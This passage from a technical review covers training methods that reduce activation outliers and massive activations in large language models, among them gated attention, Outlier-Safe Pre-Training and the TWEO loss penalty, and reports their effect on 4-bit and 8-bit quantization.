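| Ordinary | 79.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| Gated | 79.8 | 72.9 | 58.8 |

The models perform about equally well before YaRN is applied, so sinks do not seem to harm performance at lengths the model has trained on. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's sinks can't adapt when YaRN changes the position encoding, but they did not test this.

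### Changing the whole recipe

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined three changes that address the causes of alignment with single coordinates. The first replaces Adam with Muon for most of the model. Muon takes a weight matrix's averaged gradient $G$, splits it into singular vectors and singular values, and sets all the singular values to 1:

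$$G=U\Sigma V^{\top}\;\mapsto\;UV^{\top}.$$

If a rotation $R$ changes the gradient to $GR$, the update becomes $UV^{\top}R$. The update rotates with the gradient, so it does not favor any coordinate.

The second change gives RMSNorm one gain for the whole vector, as both Anthropic and Kaul and colleagues had done. The third adds a learned matrix after the embedding table and another before the final output matrix, to spread out any outliers that Adam creates. Park and colleagues still train the embeddings with Adam because using Muon there would slow training by a further 6%. Engineers can merge both added matrices into the neighbouring matrices after training.

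The next table compares models with 1.4 billion parameters after training on 100 billion tokens. Kurtosis here is 0 for a Gaussian distribution. The last column shows perplexity after plain rounding of weights, activations, keys and values to 4 bits.

| Training recipe | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
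| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Muon alone barely reduced the outliers. Combining it with only one of the other two changes left kurtosis at 67 or 703, depending on the change. Similarly, the earlier OrthoAdam removed outliers only when the normalization had a single gain.

Park and colleagues then used the full recipe to train a model on 1 trillion tokens, which took 2% longer than training with Adam. Rounded to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7% on ten tests, compared with 26.5% for a counterpart trained with Adam. Twelve open models of similar size scored between 26.2% and 29.3%.

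Training without outliers helps much less when the quantization method uses rotations. With plain 4-bit rounding, perplexity was 14,476 for the Adam model and 45.9 for the outlier-free one. QuaRot reduced these to 16.6 and 14.4, and SpinQuant to 14.9 and 13.7. Engineers who can use rotations therefore have less reason to change the training recipe.

The outlier-free model still has attention sinks but no activations more than six standard deviations from the mean. In the model trained with Adam, sink heads give strongly negative scores to most tokens other than the sink. In the outlier-free model, the scores are more balanced, and large values in queries and keys are spread over many channels. Both patterns can produce a sink because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

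### Penalizing large values directly

TWEO (Transformers Without Extreme Outliers) leaves the architecture and optimizer alone and adds a penalty to the training loss. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, apply it to the output of every layer:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{|A^{(\ell)}|}{\tau}\right)^4\right],\qquad \tau=3,\quad \lambda=0.01 .$$

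$A^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the mean covers all tokens and hidden dimensions. The fourth power makes the penalty negligible for ordinary values and enormous for massive activations. For a text of 1,024 tokens in a model of width 1,600, a value of 3,000 in one coordinate of one token in every layer would add about 6,100 to the loss, compared with a prediction loss of only about 2.5. A value of 20 would add about 0.00001.

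The team trained GPT-2-style models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. They also trained models in 16 bits and rounded them to W8A8 afterwards. Both methods used one scaling constant per tensor. Each cell gives perplexity first without the penalty, then with it.

| Parameters | Trained in 16 bits | Trained in FP8 | 16-bit model rounded to W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 20.04 / 18.68 | 169.81 / 19.26 | 86.60 / 20.82 |
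| 350M | 16.77 / 15.18 | 127.34 / 15.64 | 1,491 / 16.50 |
| 774M | 14.78 / 13.79 | 178.66 / 13.89 | 43,721 / 18.88 |
| 1.5B | 13.84 / 12.39 | 93.28 / 12.58 | 1,873 / 13.09 |
| 3B | | 76.85 / 12.24 | |
| 7B | | 67.12 / 12.02 | |

Ordinary FP8 training failed at every size, while the penalty kept the largest activation at about 20 or below. The supplement to the conference version of *TWEO* (2026) reports that, at 7 billion parameters, FP8 training with the penalty took 27% less time than ordinary 16-bit training. The penalty adds 1% to 2% to training time.

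The penalty appears to improve the 16-bit models as well. Part of this gain is misleading, because training of the ordinary 350-million and 774-million-parameter models collapsed, and their figures come from earlier checkpoints. Rounding still raises the perplexity of the 774-million-parameter TWEO model by about five points.

Perplexity improved by only 0.56 between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, with 100 billion training tokens at each size. The penalty may have held the larger models back, or they may have needed more data. Finding out which would require comparing them with ordinary 16-bit runs of the same size, but those results are missing at 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

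Liang and colleagues argue that massive activations do not depend on data. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest activation averaged 1,690 for real text and 1,622 for random tokens, while an untrained copy of the model had no large activations. The input therefore doesn't need to be meaningful to trigger them, which is expected because almost any token produces a massive activation in first position. The training data may still matter, since the weights that produce these activations come from training on real text.

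### Which released models use these changes?

Several developers have adopted one of these changes, but other researchers' measurements suggest that extreme values often remain. gpt-oss has a learned sink term, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as a model with gated attention. Alibaba also uses gates in Qwen3.5, but Su, Sun and colleagues still found large values in it. Google's Gemma 3 normalizes each block's output as well as its input, and Owen and colleagues found large values there too.

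OpenAI does not report outlier measurements in its description of the gpt-oss architecture. In arb8020's rerun of the 2022 test, both gpt-oss models still had outlier dimensions. This fits the finding by Kaul and colleagues that softmax-1 mainly affects the first token. However, that test provides little information about massive activations. OpenAI also limits the size of values inside the SwiGLU blocks, which might restrain the squaring that usually creates massive activations.

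Developers may adopt a gate or sink term for reasons other than making activations easier to quantize. Qiu and colleagues report lower loss and more stable training, which are useful even without activation quantization. OpenAI stores the expert weights of gpt-oss in about 4 bits each, but storing weights this way does not require small activations.

### Does something have to replace the outliers?

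*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers are useful during training because, together with normalization, they rescale the rest of the vector. If a model needs this rescaling, a design without outliers has to provide it some other way.

The paper tests two replacements for outliers in mixture-of-experts models with 24 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. PreAffine adds a learned scale for each dimension. Outliers still grew sharply in the first 10% of training, then shrank as a few of the learned scales grew large. GatedNorm adds a gate that depends on the input, and activations stayed low throughout training. After 4-bit rounding, the GatedNorm model lost 1.23 points, compared with 1.50 for gated attention and 2.76 for PreAffine. Moving an extreme value into a parameter seems to help less than replacing it with a gate.

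TWEO challenges this view because it suppresses the values without adding any new part. The model might shrink its whole residual stream, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. RMSNorm responds to ratios, so a value of 20 among values of 0.02 has the same effect as 2,000 among values of 2. However, with a maximum of 20, the 8-bit rounding step is about 0.16, so values of 0.02 would all become 0, yet the rounded 1.5-billion-parameter model still works well. The model must therefore have reduced the ratio too. It may rescale its vectors with more moderate values, or it may not need much rescaling.

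Explicit gates add computation, though Qiu and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 2%. Changing normalization can also make a model incompatible with existing software, so Park and colleagues designed their method so that the finished model doesn't contain the extra matrices used in training.

### Large models and long training runs

Few experiments combine a large model with a long training run. The 7-billion-parameter OP model was trained on less than one token per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter TWEO model on about 15. Liang and colleagues had not tested TWEO on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training reached about 700 tokens per parameter, but only at 1.4 billion parameters, and Park and colleagues had not tried it at 3 billion or 7 billion.

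Short runs can miss outliers that develop late. In OLMo-7B, the length of the first token's vector was still growing after hundreds of thousands of steps. Long training can also make a model harder to round even if it has no visible outliers. The outlier-free 1.4-billion-parameter model had a 4-bit perplexity of 19.6 after 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 45.9 in the later comparison of rounding methods, which apparently used the version trained on a trillion tokens.

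Gated attention has the best support at scale, with controlled comparisons at 15 billion parameters and at 3.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba has since used it in much larger models. But gating only reduces massive activations, and the methods that keep every value small have not had a comparable test.
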